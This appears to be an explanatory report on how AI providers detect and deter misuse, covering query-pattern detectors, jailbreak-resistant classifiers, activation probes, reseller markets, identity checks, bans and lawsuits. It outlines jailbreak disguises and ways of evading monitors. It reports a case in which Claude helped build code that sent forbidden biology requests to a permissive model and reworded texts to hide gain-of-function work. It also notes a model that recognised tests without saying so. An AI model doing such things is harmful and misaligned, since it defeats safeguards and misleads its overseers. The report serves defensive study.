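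Another simplification was to assume that the provider has unlimited memory. Chen and colleagues calculated that a customer sending Google's image service the maximum of 1,800 queries a minute would produce 10.8 million in 100 hours. Stored as encoded points, these would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost the provider only about 14 cents a month. Comparing each new picture with millions of old ones is a bigger burden, and keeping customers' queries raises privacy concerns. If the provider deletes old queries, a patient attacker can wait for that to happen before sending more. But even a short memory slows an attacker down a lot. If the provider kept queries for 100 hours, the attack that triggered 97 detections would take over a year to complete without triggering any.

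The most important gap is that Zheng and colleagues tested only whether a provider can catch an attacker searching for a program. The attacker does the forbidden work later, with the finished program, and each query then contains the same frame around a new picture. On AlexNet, the medical image fills about 80% of the input and the frame only 20%, so successive queries might differ enough to avoid detection. In the square-counting attack of 2018, the frame fills almost 99%, so the queries would look much more alike. The study measured neither case, so its detection rates are weak evidence of whether a provider would catch a customer who already has a working program.

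### Innocent customers who send similar pictures

Zheng and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of innocent queries. They calculated it by assuming that customers send ImageNet's validation photographs, which cover 1,000 categories, in random order. Even at that rate, a business that sends 10,000 pictures can expect about ten false flags, and a single flag is enough to close its account. Chen and colleagues, who used the same rate, concede that a provider may need a lower one in practice.

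Real customers often send much less varied pictures. A car park operator might submit a frame from the same fixed camera every few seconds, with only the cars changing. Lee and colleagues used 100 sequences of camera stills and two classifiers to test whether such pictures cause false alarms in Blacklight, which compares each query with those from all accounts instead of one. With its recommended settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences on one classifier and 96 on the other. Retuning it removed these false alarms, but it then caught only 53 and 41 of 100 attacks, down from all 100.

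Lee and colleagues reduced the conflict by adding a second test. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the classifier's scores tend to drift as the search goes on. A camera's queries don't depend on the answers, so its scores should show no such trend. Their detector first looks for similar queries and then checks the scores for this drift. In their experiments, it flagged every attack and none of the camera sequences. Those attacks were meant to cause errors, but a search for an adversarial program also responds to earlier scores, so the same check might work there, though nobody seems to have tried it.

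### Does the method carry over to language models?

Most people who misuse language models just ask for what they want, so there is no search to detect. Looking for patterns in queries is more relevant when they have to send many related ones, for example to find a jailbreak by trial and error, copy a model through distillation, or divide a forbidden project into harmless-looking pieces.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) lists three problems with applying the method to prompts instead of pictures. An attacker can reword a prompt freely, so the detector has to compare meanings. An attacker can also spread the prompts over many accounts, so the detector has to cover all of them. Finally, innocent users often send similar requests, so similarity alone is not a sign of an attack. An online shop that uses one template to generate 5,000 product descriptions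 would look much like the operator in Bangladesh who requested political fabrications in fixed batches.

Within a single session, detectors can handle some of this repetition. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector meant to stop users from extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions through a series of questions. The detector links each prompt to the most similar earlier one. People who edit a text or correct a program also send many similar prompts, so when a group of linked prompts grows unusually large, a small neural network examines the pattern of links.

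In tests on ordinary conversations, the detector caught every attack query but wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of innocent ones. Zheng and colleagues had set their threshold for a rate of 0.1%. The detector covers only one session at a time and doesn't address attacks spread over several accounts.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies the harder case, in which a distiller uses many accounts and the provider has no payment or network data to connect them. Its monitor searches for groups of accounts whose topics shift in the same direction, then compares the most distinctive group with those of past weeks. In a test on real chatbot conversations, it caught simple distillation campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, depending on the version, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that analyzed each account separately caught almost none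 in earlier trials.

Detection is limited by what Khilar calls benign coordination, in which innocent users send similar queries. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework problem on the same evening, for example. A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive innocent group that week. Suppose that such a group appears in a given week with probability π and sends exactly the kinds of queries that a campaign would. Any monitor then flags both equally often. If the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a share α of weeks without a campaign, it can catch a campaign in at most a share α ÷ π of the weeks when one is running. With α = 1% and π = 10%, even the best monitor catches the campaign in at most one week in ten.

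Khilar's own monitor ran into this problem. When innocent customers tested the model on a standard set of maths questions from three or ten accounts, one version raised the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as for real distillation. The successful tests were also easier than a provider's actual task, because the attacker controlled at least 14% of the accounts. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. (Some large campaigns are careless enough to make this unnecessary. Anthropic linked the accounts in the largest distillation campaign it has reported because they all used one fixed prompt.)

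A monitor can detect more misuse if it also considers what the prompts ask for. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, used a language model to score each conversation for signs of a cyberattack. Their system groups similar conversations from different accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious ones, a second check examines their content together to determine whether to block them.

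In simulated traffic, this approach caught attacks split over several accounts about 30% earlier than a monitor that judged each conversation separately, and it added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. Innocent conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 or 100 to one in the main experiments. The advantage narrowed when the volume of innocent traffic became very large, as it is on any popular service.

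## How do providers look for forbidden uses of language models?

A forbidden request written in ordinary words often has no telltale pattern, so the provider has to judge what the user is asking for. No single check does this reliably, so large providers combine several. Some checks run while the model is answering and can stop the answer, while others examine stored conversations and help the provider decide what to do about an account.

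| Layer | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | The conversation | An answer or a refusal |
| Screening classifier | The prompt, and the answer as the model writes it | A score; a high one stops the answer |
| Detector on internal activity | The numbers that the model calculates as it reads and writes | A score, or a description in words |
| Summaries | Many stored conversations | Short descriptions that analysts can sort and search |
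| Human investigation | Flagged accounts, network data, tips from outside | A judgement about who is behind an account and what they are doing |

### Refusals by the model itself

The model's own refusals cover every conversation and need no extra system, but a misuser sees each refusal at once and can try again. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, which the company links to a technology firm in Istanbul. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused to help, so the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

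A refusal also leaves the account open. Unless the provider records it, nobody at the company learns that someone asked.

### Screening classifiers

A screening classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or answers and flags forbidden use. A prompt that gets the main model to cooperate must still get past the classifier. Anthropic trains small language models as classifiers on artificial examples, guided by a written set of rules called a constitution. In the first version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Anthropic's chatbot site, the two classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

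*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that design. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a long harmless text and have the model reassemble them, or get the model to answer in code words, so that an answer about chemicals appears to be about food flavourings. In both cases, the prompt and the answer can each look harmless alone. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing.

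Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a test of hard science questions, but 49% under one attack of this kind and 32.3% under another. Because those two results differed so much, the researchers worried that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

The exchange classifier took about 50% more computation to run than the older pair, so the researchers put a lighter classifier in front of it. The lighter one checks all traffic and passes on about 10%. Only the second classifier can trigger a refusal, so the first can raise many false alarms without blocking harmless requests on its own. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its first stage determines only whether a conversation is about biology, and a classifier that needs more computation then judges the ones that are.

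### Detectors that read internal activity

For every token it processes, a language model calculates long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe turns them into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The developer finds W and b by training on labelled exchanges. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

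A probe adds almost no computation because the model has to calculate the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that reacted to individual tokens would stop many harmless answers, so in training the researchers average the raw score, W·ψ + b, over 16 tokens. Suppose one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2 each. The first token alone would give a probability of more than 99.9%, but the average score is −1.4, which gives about 20%.

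The training labels also pose a difficulty because they apply to whole exchanges. If a conversation begins with ordinary chemistry and turns to weapons at the end, the whole conversation is labeled "harmful", and standard training would teach the probe to flag the chemistry too. The researchers' method gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores highest for harm, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without penalty.

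They tested the probe on about 7,000 stored attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attempts produced a harmful answer that the probe missed. A separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar result, but the probe flagged more innocent scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

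Researchers outside the large providers are trying to make such detectors more specific. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that looks for small elements of activity, such as "create content" or "personal information", and combines them in logical rules. A rule for phishing might require several elements at once. The developers hope people will share these rules openly, as security teams already do with rules for spotting malware. SC Media reports that the method works across languages and can detect malicious intent in prompts altered to get past a filter, but gives no error rates.

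### How well the combined system works

Cunningham and colleagues' final system runs a probe on every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. For a month starting December 1, 2025, they ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

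Outside testers were invited to test the system's strength by looking for a jailbreak that would work on eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. Another language model graded the answers. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system.

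| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Test queries | Jailbreaks per 100,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Cost relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

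The new design adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model, whereas Sharma and colleagues found that the older one added about a quarter. The improvement in the refusal rate is smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but in its own tests the older design's rate was 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

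The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break is weaker, because it depends on a single jailbreak. If the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break, a difference at least this large in the newer one's favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed during the series. The definition of a high-risk jailbreak leaves out attacks that get answers to only four or five questions, which might be all a particular attacker needs.

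Paid testers may not be the most capable attackers. Experts outside the reward programme found jailbreaks for the two-classifier system that worked on every question, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced in October 2026 that the company had met its goal of building an automated attack system at least as good as all its outside testers combined. The comparison covered tests of its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Such a system lets Anthropic fix weaknesses sooner, but a well-funded attacker could presumably build one too.

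These tests also can't measure what share of real misuse the system catches, since nobody knows how many forbidden requests passed unnoticed in the December traffic. And they cover only weapons of mass destruction. A classifier trained for that purpose can't be expected to flag requests for fake news or phone-monitoring software.

### Turning activations into words

A probe finds only what its developers trained it to find. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended tool. It consists of two copies of the model under study, which they train to do opposite jobs:

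1. The first copy receives a list of activations, a, and writes a description in ordinary language.
2. The second copy receives only that description and produces a new list, â.
3. Training rewards both copies for making â as close to a as possible.

If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can't reconstruct the original numbers, so the first learns to write informative text. The training doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, but the researchers found that it usually reads as a plausible account and becomes more informative as training goes on. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to find cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't said so.

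By December 2026, tools that translate a model's internal activity into words supported some of the monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies how models function internally, judges in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team is interested in them partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less evidence for a monitor that reads only the text. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

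This work is mainly meant to catch misbehaviour by the model, such as an attempt to cover up a forbidden action. It is less clear how much it helps against misuse by customers. A description of the model's activity could show that the model has detected a disguised request, but it can't supply information the model doesn't have, such as whether a security tester has the owner's permission.

### Why most flags can be wrong

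Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is forbidden. A detector catches 90% of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Forbidden | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
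| Not flagged | 100 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,101 |

Only 900 of the 10,899 flags are right, or about 8%. A provider that banned everyone the detector flagged would mostly ban innocent people.

The rarer the misuse, the larger the share of refusals that are mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues' system would refuse 5,000 out of 10 million queries. If one query in a million sought help with a weapon of mass destruction, only ten of the 10 million would, and at least 4,990 of the refusals would be mistakes. That may be acceptable when a mistake denies someone one answer, but it would be much harder to justify if each mistake closed someone's account or led to a report to the police.

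Providers can detect misuse more accurately by combining signals from an account's history. Suppose that the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 conversations each, and that all the misuse comes from 200 accounts with five forbidden conversations each. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least two flagged conversations, it will catch nearly all of the 200 misusers. Each of the 499,800 innocent accounts has about a 0.019% chance of reaching two flags, so about 94 of them will be investigated too. About two thirds of the investigated accounts are then guilty, even with the same detector.

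This calculation wrongly assumes that false alarms are spread randomly among innocent users. A virologist may trigger a biology classifier every working day. Repeated flags are therefore weaker evidence of misuse than the calculation implies, and investigators need other signals, such as the account's location or the institution behind the work. People misusing a model can also spread their requests over so many accounts that none is flagged twice.

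### Summaries of many conversations

Analysts can't read millions of conversations, but they can have a language model summarise each one in a sentence or two. They can then group and count similar summaries, and open the originals only where a pattern looks suspicious. A model can also summarise an account's whole history. For its study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic summarised what it had observed on each account. Automated safeguards and human investigators had both helped find those accounts. The company then extended its probes to cover signs of high-risk behaviour it had found in the study.

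A user's history matters most when each request looks ordinary on its own. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to request price quotes, search for suppliers and draft tender documents, which are routine tasks in almost any purchasing department. But together the requests showed that the manager was buying European goods through China and Hong Kong for Russian government and defence customers, while concealing who would receive them. Claude had also written briefings that openly described the plan as a way to evade European trade controls, so an analyst who found one of them wouldn't have needed the other requests to recognise the scheme.

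A summary can omit the detail that reveals misuse. For example, a summary of Mali's surveillance system that mentioned only a telephone database would leave out the fact that the system lacks a warrant check. Grouping also works badly when someone misuses a model only once, because there is no pattern to find.

### How investigators uncovered a virus research platform

In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier for dangerous biology blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Such research can help develop vaccines but can also produce a more dangerous virus.

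The second signal was that the researchers, whom the application presented as civilians, planned to do the work at a military research institute. The classifier had already blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic looked further because of the combination of subject and institution.

Investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to hide its origin and used a service with zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of prompts and answers. But the developers built the platform with Claude through resold and fake accounts that were outside that arrangement. They referred to the scientists as customers who were sensitive to blocked requests, and had added a mechanism that sent requests to another company's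 model if Claude would refuse them.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developers returned within days. They then created an automatic test that failed if a forbidden biology prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described the task as reducing excessive refusals. It also edited texts from the chikungunya project so that they described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain.

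Investigators got their first lead from the classifier, but the developers also had a reason to avoid it by sending their most revealing requests elsewhere. Human investigators can find out who is behind an account and how the work is organised, but in a case like this they can't determine what someone intends to do with a virus.

The other biology cases show the limits of screening more plainly. One researcher worked on adapting bird flu to mammals using only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers blocked such work on stronger models. Another had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application concerned viruses related to smallpox, and the classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The classifier also left two toxin projects largely unhindered, because it was designed to keep novices from making known weapons, not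 to stop experts from studying new compounds.

### Customers whose use the provider can't follow

A classifier can, in principle, work under zero data retention, because it needs the text only while the model is answering. But the provider can't later search the conversations, summarise them or compare them with new ones. Businesses have good reasons to want zero retention, such as protecting patients' records or trade secrets. In the chikungunya case, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention after Anthropic banned the accounts it found.

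A deployer creates a different problem, because its single account carries the traffic of many people. A large travel company will collect several false flags through volume alone, so a provider that acts on two flags would treat it as a misuser. If the provider looks at the share of flagged conversations instead, it will miss one dangerous customer among thousands of harmless ones. The smallpox-related application came through an account that Anthropic identified as a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. A deployer could attach a coded identifier to each end user so that the provider can tell them apart without learning their names, but a dishonest deployer could falsify the identifiers.

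A prompt that looks honest may not show what a deployer promises its customers, as with the dating apps that passed off Claude's characters as human. Someone has to look outside the conversations to discover this kind of deception.

Stolen access also makes misuse harder to detect, because the activity appears under the legitimate owner's name and the attacker can benefit from the account's good history. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, the codes that let software use an AI account, and switched between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own traffic.

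### Privacy, and how much monitoring is justified

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and monitoring exposes this information to more software and sometimes to more people. Investigating misuse can also expose third parties' information. When Chinese laboratories secretly passed their customers' conversations to Claude, the data Anthropic found included names, email addresses and company secrets from hundreds of people who hadn't knowingly dealt with Anthropic.

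Reading a model's internal activity also creates a privacy risk. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built can reveal traits the model has inferred from context, such as a user's gender or occupation, which the user may never have stated. A provider that stores these descriptions while looking for misuse creates new personal data, which may remain even after names are removed from the original conversation.

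The best argument for wide monitoring is that providers can see things nobody else can. An AI provider may see propaganda while it is being planned, whereas a social media company usually discovers it once it is already circulating. Anthropic also argues that providers will learn of threats that even governments can't see, and that early warning could allow policy changes or, in extreme cases, police action. The Moscow procurement case supports the narrower point that some harmful projects become visible only when someone compares many requests.

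But a provider that can search every conversation for weapons research can also search for dissidents, journalists' sources or women seeking an illegal abortion, and a government could order it to do so. People who know this may avoid asking about sensitive but legitimate matters. False alarms are also likely to affect scientists, security testers and novelists who write about crime more than other users.

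Determined misusers can switch to a less closely monitored model, as the virus platform did. That weakens the case for wide monitoring but doesn't refute it, because having to use a weaker model hinders them. The bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help from the older Claude models.

The case for monitoring therefore seems strongest where the possible harm is catastrophic and the subject is narrow. A screening check that runs during the answer, and keeps a record only when the score is high, intrudes little on an innocent user's privacy. Storing every conversation so that analysts can search it later intrudes more on everyone's, and the provider should have to show that the misuse it wants to catch is serious enough to justify this. Anthropic's explicit argument for data retention concerns advanced biology, and it doesn't automatically apply to spam or political leaflets.

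## How can providers control access and act against misusers?

When a provider identifies a misuser, it usually closes the account, but this achieves little if a replacement is cheap. The detector that Zheng and colleagues tested would have forced an attacker to use about 1,800 accounts to find one adversarial program. If an account cost 50 cents, that would come to $900. At $30 an account, it would be $54,000. (Both prices are invented.)

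### The market in resold access

Resellers sell access to AI models through accounts they have collected. Okta, which sells login and identity software, investigated this market in August 2026 and found discounts of 70% to 90%. One service, Poison Claude, pooled Amazon cloud accounts that came with $100 of free credit and charged 5% to 15% of the official price per token. Its customers paid in cryptocurrency and set their software to send prompts to Poison Claude's server, which forwarded each prompt through a pooled account.

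Another service, Ecomagent, claimed to use the credits that large companies give to startups. Google offers up to $350,000 and Anthropic up to $100,000, so one successful false application could be worth a thousand or more of the $100 accounts.

Poison Claude's operators accidentally exposed a status page that listed 881 users, 872 of them active. Since 99% of users were listed as active, "active" may only mean that the operators hadn't closed their accounts. Okta also sells products to counter fake sign-ups, and one of its figures is doubtful. Okta counted over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video service. The August study dates them to a three-year period, but Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, an Okta article published a month later, dates them all to one month.

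Researchers who have no such products to sell have found the same market. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched the code behind academic papers and identified 17 resale services used in 187 papers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and 11 used freely available relay software. Many of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where American providers restrict access. These buyers broke the providers' rules to get access, but they probably wanted it for ordinary research.

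Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes a supply chain in which some businesses register accounts in bulk, others supply foreign phone numbers for sign-up checks, and relay operators sell the access. A banned operator can therefore buy new accounts and be running again within hours. Qian relies partly on informal conversations, but Anthropic also reports that resellers' networks replace each banned account with a new one. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, reports that resellers also route requests through unprotected customer-support bots. Chatbots like Chipotle's Pepper could therefore attract commercial resellers as well as pranksters.

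### What a reseller hides

A provider normally knows a customer's network address, payment details and history of requests. If the customer goes through a reseller, the provider sees the reseller's address and whatever details the reseller used to open the account. The reseller may also combine many customers' requests in one account or spread one customer's requests across many accounts.

Resellers that route customers' requests through a pool of accounts undermine detection based on an account's history. Suppose a customer sends six forbidden requests through a pool of 200 accounts, with the account chosen at random each time. There is a 93% chance that all six go through different accounts, so a provider that investigates only accounts with two or more flags would probably miss this customer. If the provider closes one of the accounts, the reseller can switch to another without the customer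 noticing. A classifier that screens prompts still works, because the prompt has to reach the model whichever account sends it.

Resellers can read everything their customers send. Chinese developers told Qian that some operators make most of their money by selling this material as training data, though nobody has verified how common this is. Resellers can also substitute a cheaper model for the one a customer requested. Zhang and colleagues tested three services and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers. Eleven of the 24 connections they checked failed a test of the model's identity. So some people who think they are using a famous model are probably using another one, and a reseller's customer numbers may overstate how much access to that model it provides.

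### Checks on new customers

In April 2026, Anthropic began verifying some users' identities through a company called Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine account checks. They need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also provide their legal name, address and registration number. Persona stores the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

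Honest people can fail this check. Persona doesn't accept scans, mobile driving licences or temporary paper documents, so someone whose only valid ID is on a phone can't pass. Others may not want to hand over a passport, and TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about how the companies might store and use their data.

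Resellers can get around the identity check. Qian describes AI-generated documents and recruiters who find people in poorer countries to pass the check in person. As a precedent, she cites Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30 on the black market. At such prices, identity checks would hinder someone who needs thousands of accounts much more than someone who needs one. People who sell their identity may also be blamed for what others do with it. The checks seem easiest to justify for dangerous capabilities that few people need, because fewer honest users would have to pass them.

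Okta recommends requiring users to sign up with a passkey, a secret stored on their phone or computer that lets them log in without a password. Okta hasn't seen passkeys used in any sign-up fraud it tracks, but this is weak evidence because most sites don't require passkeys, so fraudsters have little reason to defeat them. Passkeys also don't verify a user's identity. Okta acknowledges that requiring them would make mass registration by bots uneconomic but wouldn't stop a determined person.

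Providers can also score new accounts for risk. The payment company Stripe estimates that one in six new sign-ups at AI companies comes from someone stealing tokens (Roberts, 2026, *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking*). Stripe sells a tool that scores each new account by its network address, email domain and device. One client used the tool to block suspicious accounts, and the share of its potential customers who paid rose from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3.

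If the number of paying customers stayed the same, this client turned away 88% of the people who would otherwise have been counted. That is far more than one in six, and some of them may have been honest people who wanted to try the product but would not have bought it. Turning away either these people or fraudsters raises the conversion rate, so a better rate doesn't show how many of each were turned away. Some startups have ended free trials altogether, which affects every honest newcomer.

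### Stolen keys and spending limits

Sign-up checks don't help when a thief takes over an account whose owner has already passed them. Kirk reports that one software architect received a bill for $25,000 of AI use he hadn't authorised, and that an organisation's bill reached almost $1 million. In August 2026, Okta examined data that criminals had stolen from 5,871 infected computers. The data contained dozens of working API keys and thousands of valid session tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in. A thief who copies a session token can get in without a password or a second security check.

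Okta advises providers to replace permanent keys with ones that expire quickly and allow only specific actions, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless. Expiring keys do little against pooled accounts, because a reseller who controls an account can keep requesting new ones. Poison Claude's customers didn't need Anthropic's or Amazon's keys anyway, since they used a key to Poison Claude's own server.

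Spending limits reduce the damage from stolen keys. Willison wants providers to offer strict caps that stop his own applications as soon as their spending reaches an amount he has chosen. Kirk also recommends restricting keys to a list of approved network addresses. However, a cap could shut down an online shop's assistant on its busiest day, and an address list could lock out an employee who is travelling. Neither measure does much to stop a fraudster who pays to generate a few hundred scam emails.

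### Linking accounts and sharing findings

If a provider can show that several accounts belong to the same operation, it can close them together. Anthropic linked accounts used by the Chinese company DeepSeek through their identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It found Moonshot's campaign harder to recognise because Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types. Resellers make accounts harder still to link by mixing a distiller's requests with those of unrelated customers.

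Shared payment details and addresses are also normal among colleagues, so a provider that treats them as proof could ban a whole office for one person's misuse. *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately* mentions recent reports of entire companies losing access to Claude, but this is weak evidence of how often it happens.

Providers can also warn each other. Anthropic shares technical signs of misuse with other AI companies, cloud companies and authorities, and partners who had seen the same activity helped it identify some distillers. But a company that receives a warning may not act on it. Cloudflare carried traffic for Poison Claude's websites. After Okta reported Poison Claude, Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site but, as of July 16, 2026, had declined to act against a second address. Sharing can also spread mistakes, because a false accusation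 could make someone lose access to several services at once.

### How often are bans wrong?

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses on appeal. The newest figures below come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the oldest from its *Platform Security* (2025). For late 2025, the number of bans comes from an earlier edition of *System Trust and Reporting*, and the appeal figures come from *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*, which repeats Anthropic's own figures.

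| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Success rate of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, the number of bans rose almost eightfold and the number overturned rose about 25-fold. Overturned bans may have risen faster because Anthropic started banning people on weaker evidence or because it became more generous in reviewing appeals.

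They also don't show the true rate of wrongful bans. The 42,000 overturned bans are about 0.4% of all bans in that half-year, but most banned users never appealed, and some of them may have been innocent. If 11% of all bans were wrong, 1.2 million accounts would have been wrongly banned. That estimate is probably much too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and someone who registers accounts in bulk can open another instead of appealing.

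The totals also combine bans made for different reasons. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location. Someone banned because of their location may never have asked Claude for anything harmful.

To appeal, users log in with the banned account and fill in a form. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline, so a business that depends on the model could lose customers while it waits. Individual subscribers banned under the usage policy can still export their data.

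### Breach of terms and computer crime

Providers and deployers can also take misusers to court. After programmers connected Chipotle's support bot to a coding tool, some people suggested that this violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised computer access. The lawyers who spoke to Gizmodo thought this highly unlikely. One of them, Joseph DeMarco, said that nobody had guessed a password or hacked anything, and compared it to taking too many free cheese samples in a shop.

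A claim for breach of contract is more plausible. Chipotle's terms forbid users to modify its services except as reasonably necessary for their intended purpose. Yafit Lev-Aritz, the law professor, thinks repurposing a support bot as a programming tool falls outside that exception. But Chipotle would struggle to calculate its losses, because the bot is free to use and the extra traffic hardly affected its costs.

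The project's creators took a greater risk by publishing instructions for doing the same to other companies' bots. Lev-Aritz argues that this invitation is evidence of intent, which could strengthen a computer-crime case, and that it gives more companies a reason to sue. These are opinions given to a journalist, and Chipotle had not sued, so no court had tested them. They also concern a free bot that anyone can use, and someone who uses a stolen key has a much weaker defence.

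### Microsoft's suit against resellers

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group in a federal court in Virginia over the misuse of AI services. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected customers' login details that had been exposed on public websites and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. It altered what the services could do and resold access, with instructions for making forbidden images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. The complaint also covers OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use of Its Generative AI Services*.

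Microsoft didn't know the defendants' names at first, so it sued ten unidentified people. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. The suit also helped Microsoft gather information. Some suspected members sent its lawyers emails blaming one another, while others posted the lawyers' personal details online.

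In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in several countries. No final judgment seems to have been reported since.

The seizure clearly disrupted this operation and alarmed its members. Microsoft describes their reaction as evidence of a powerful deterrent, but it doesn't show that the seizure discouraged other people, and resellers were advertising openly in 2026. A lawsuit seems more useful for identifying the organisers of a serious operation and taking down its infrastructure than for dealing with thousands of small sellers, many of them in countries where an American judgment would be hard to enforce.

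### Who is responsible for a repurposed system under EU law?

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as tools for hiring and some medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer or anyone else who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider.

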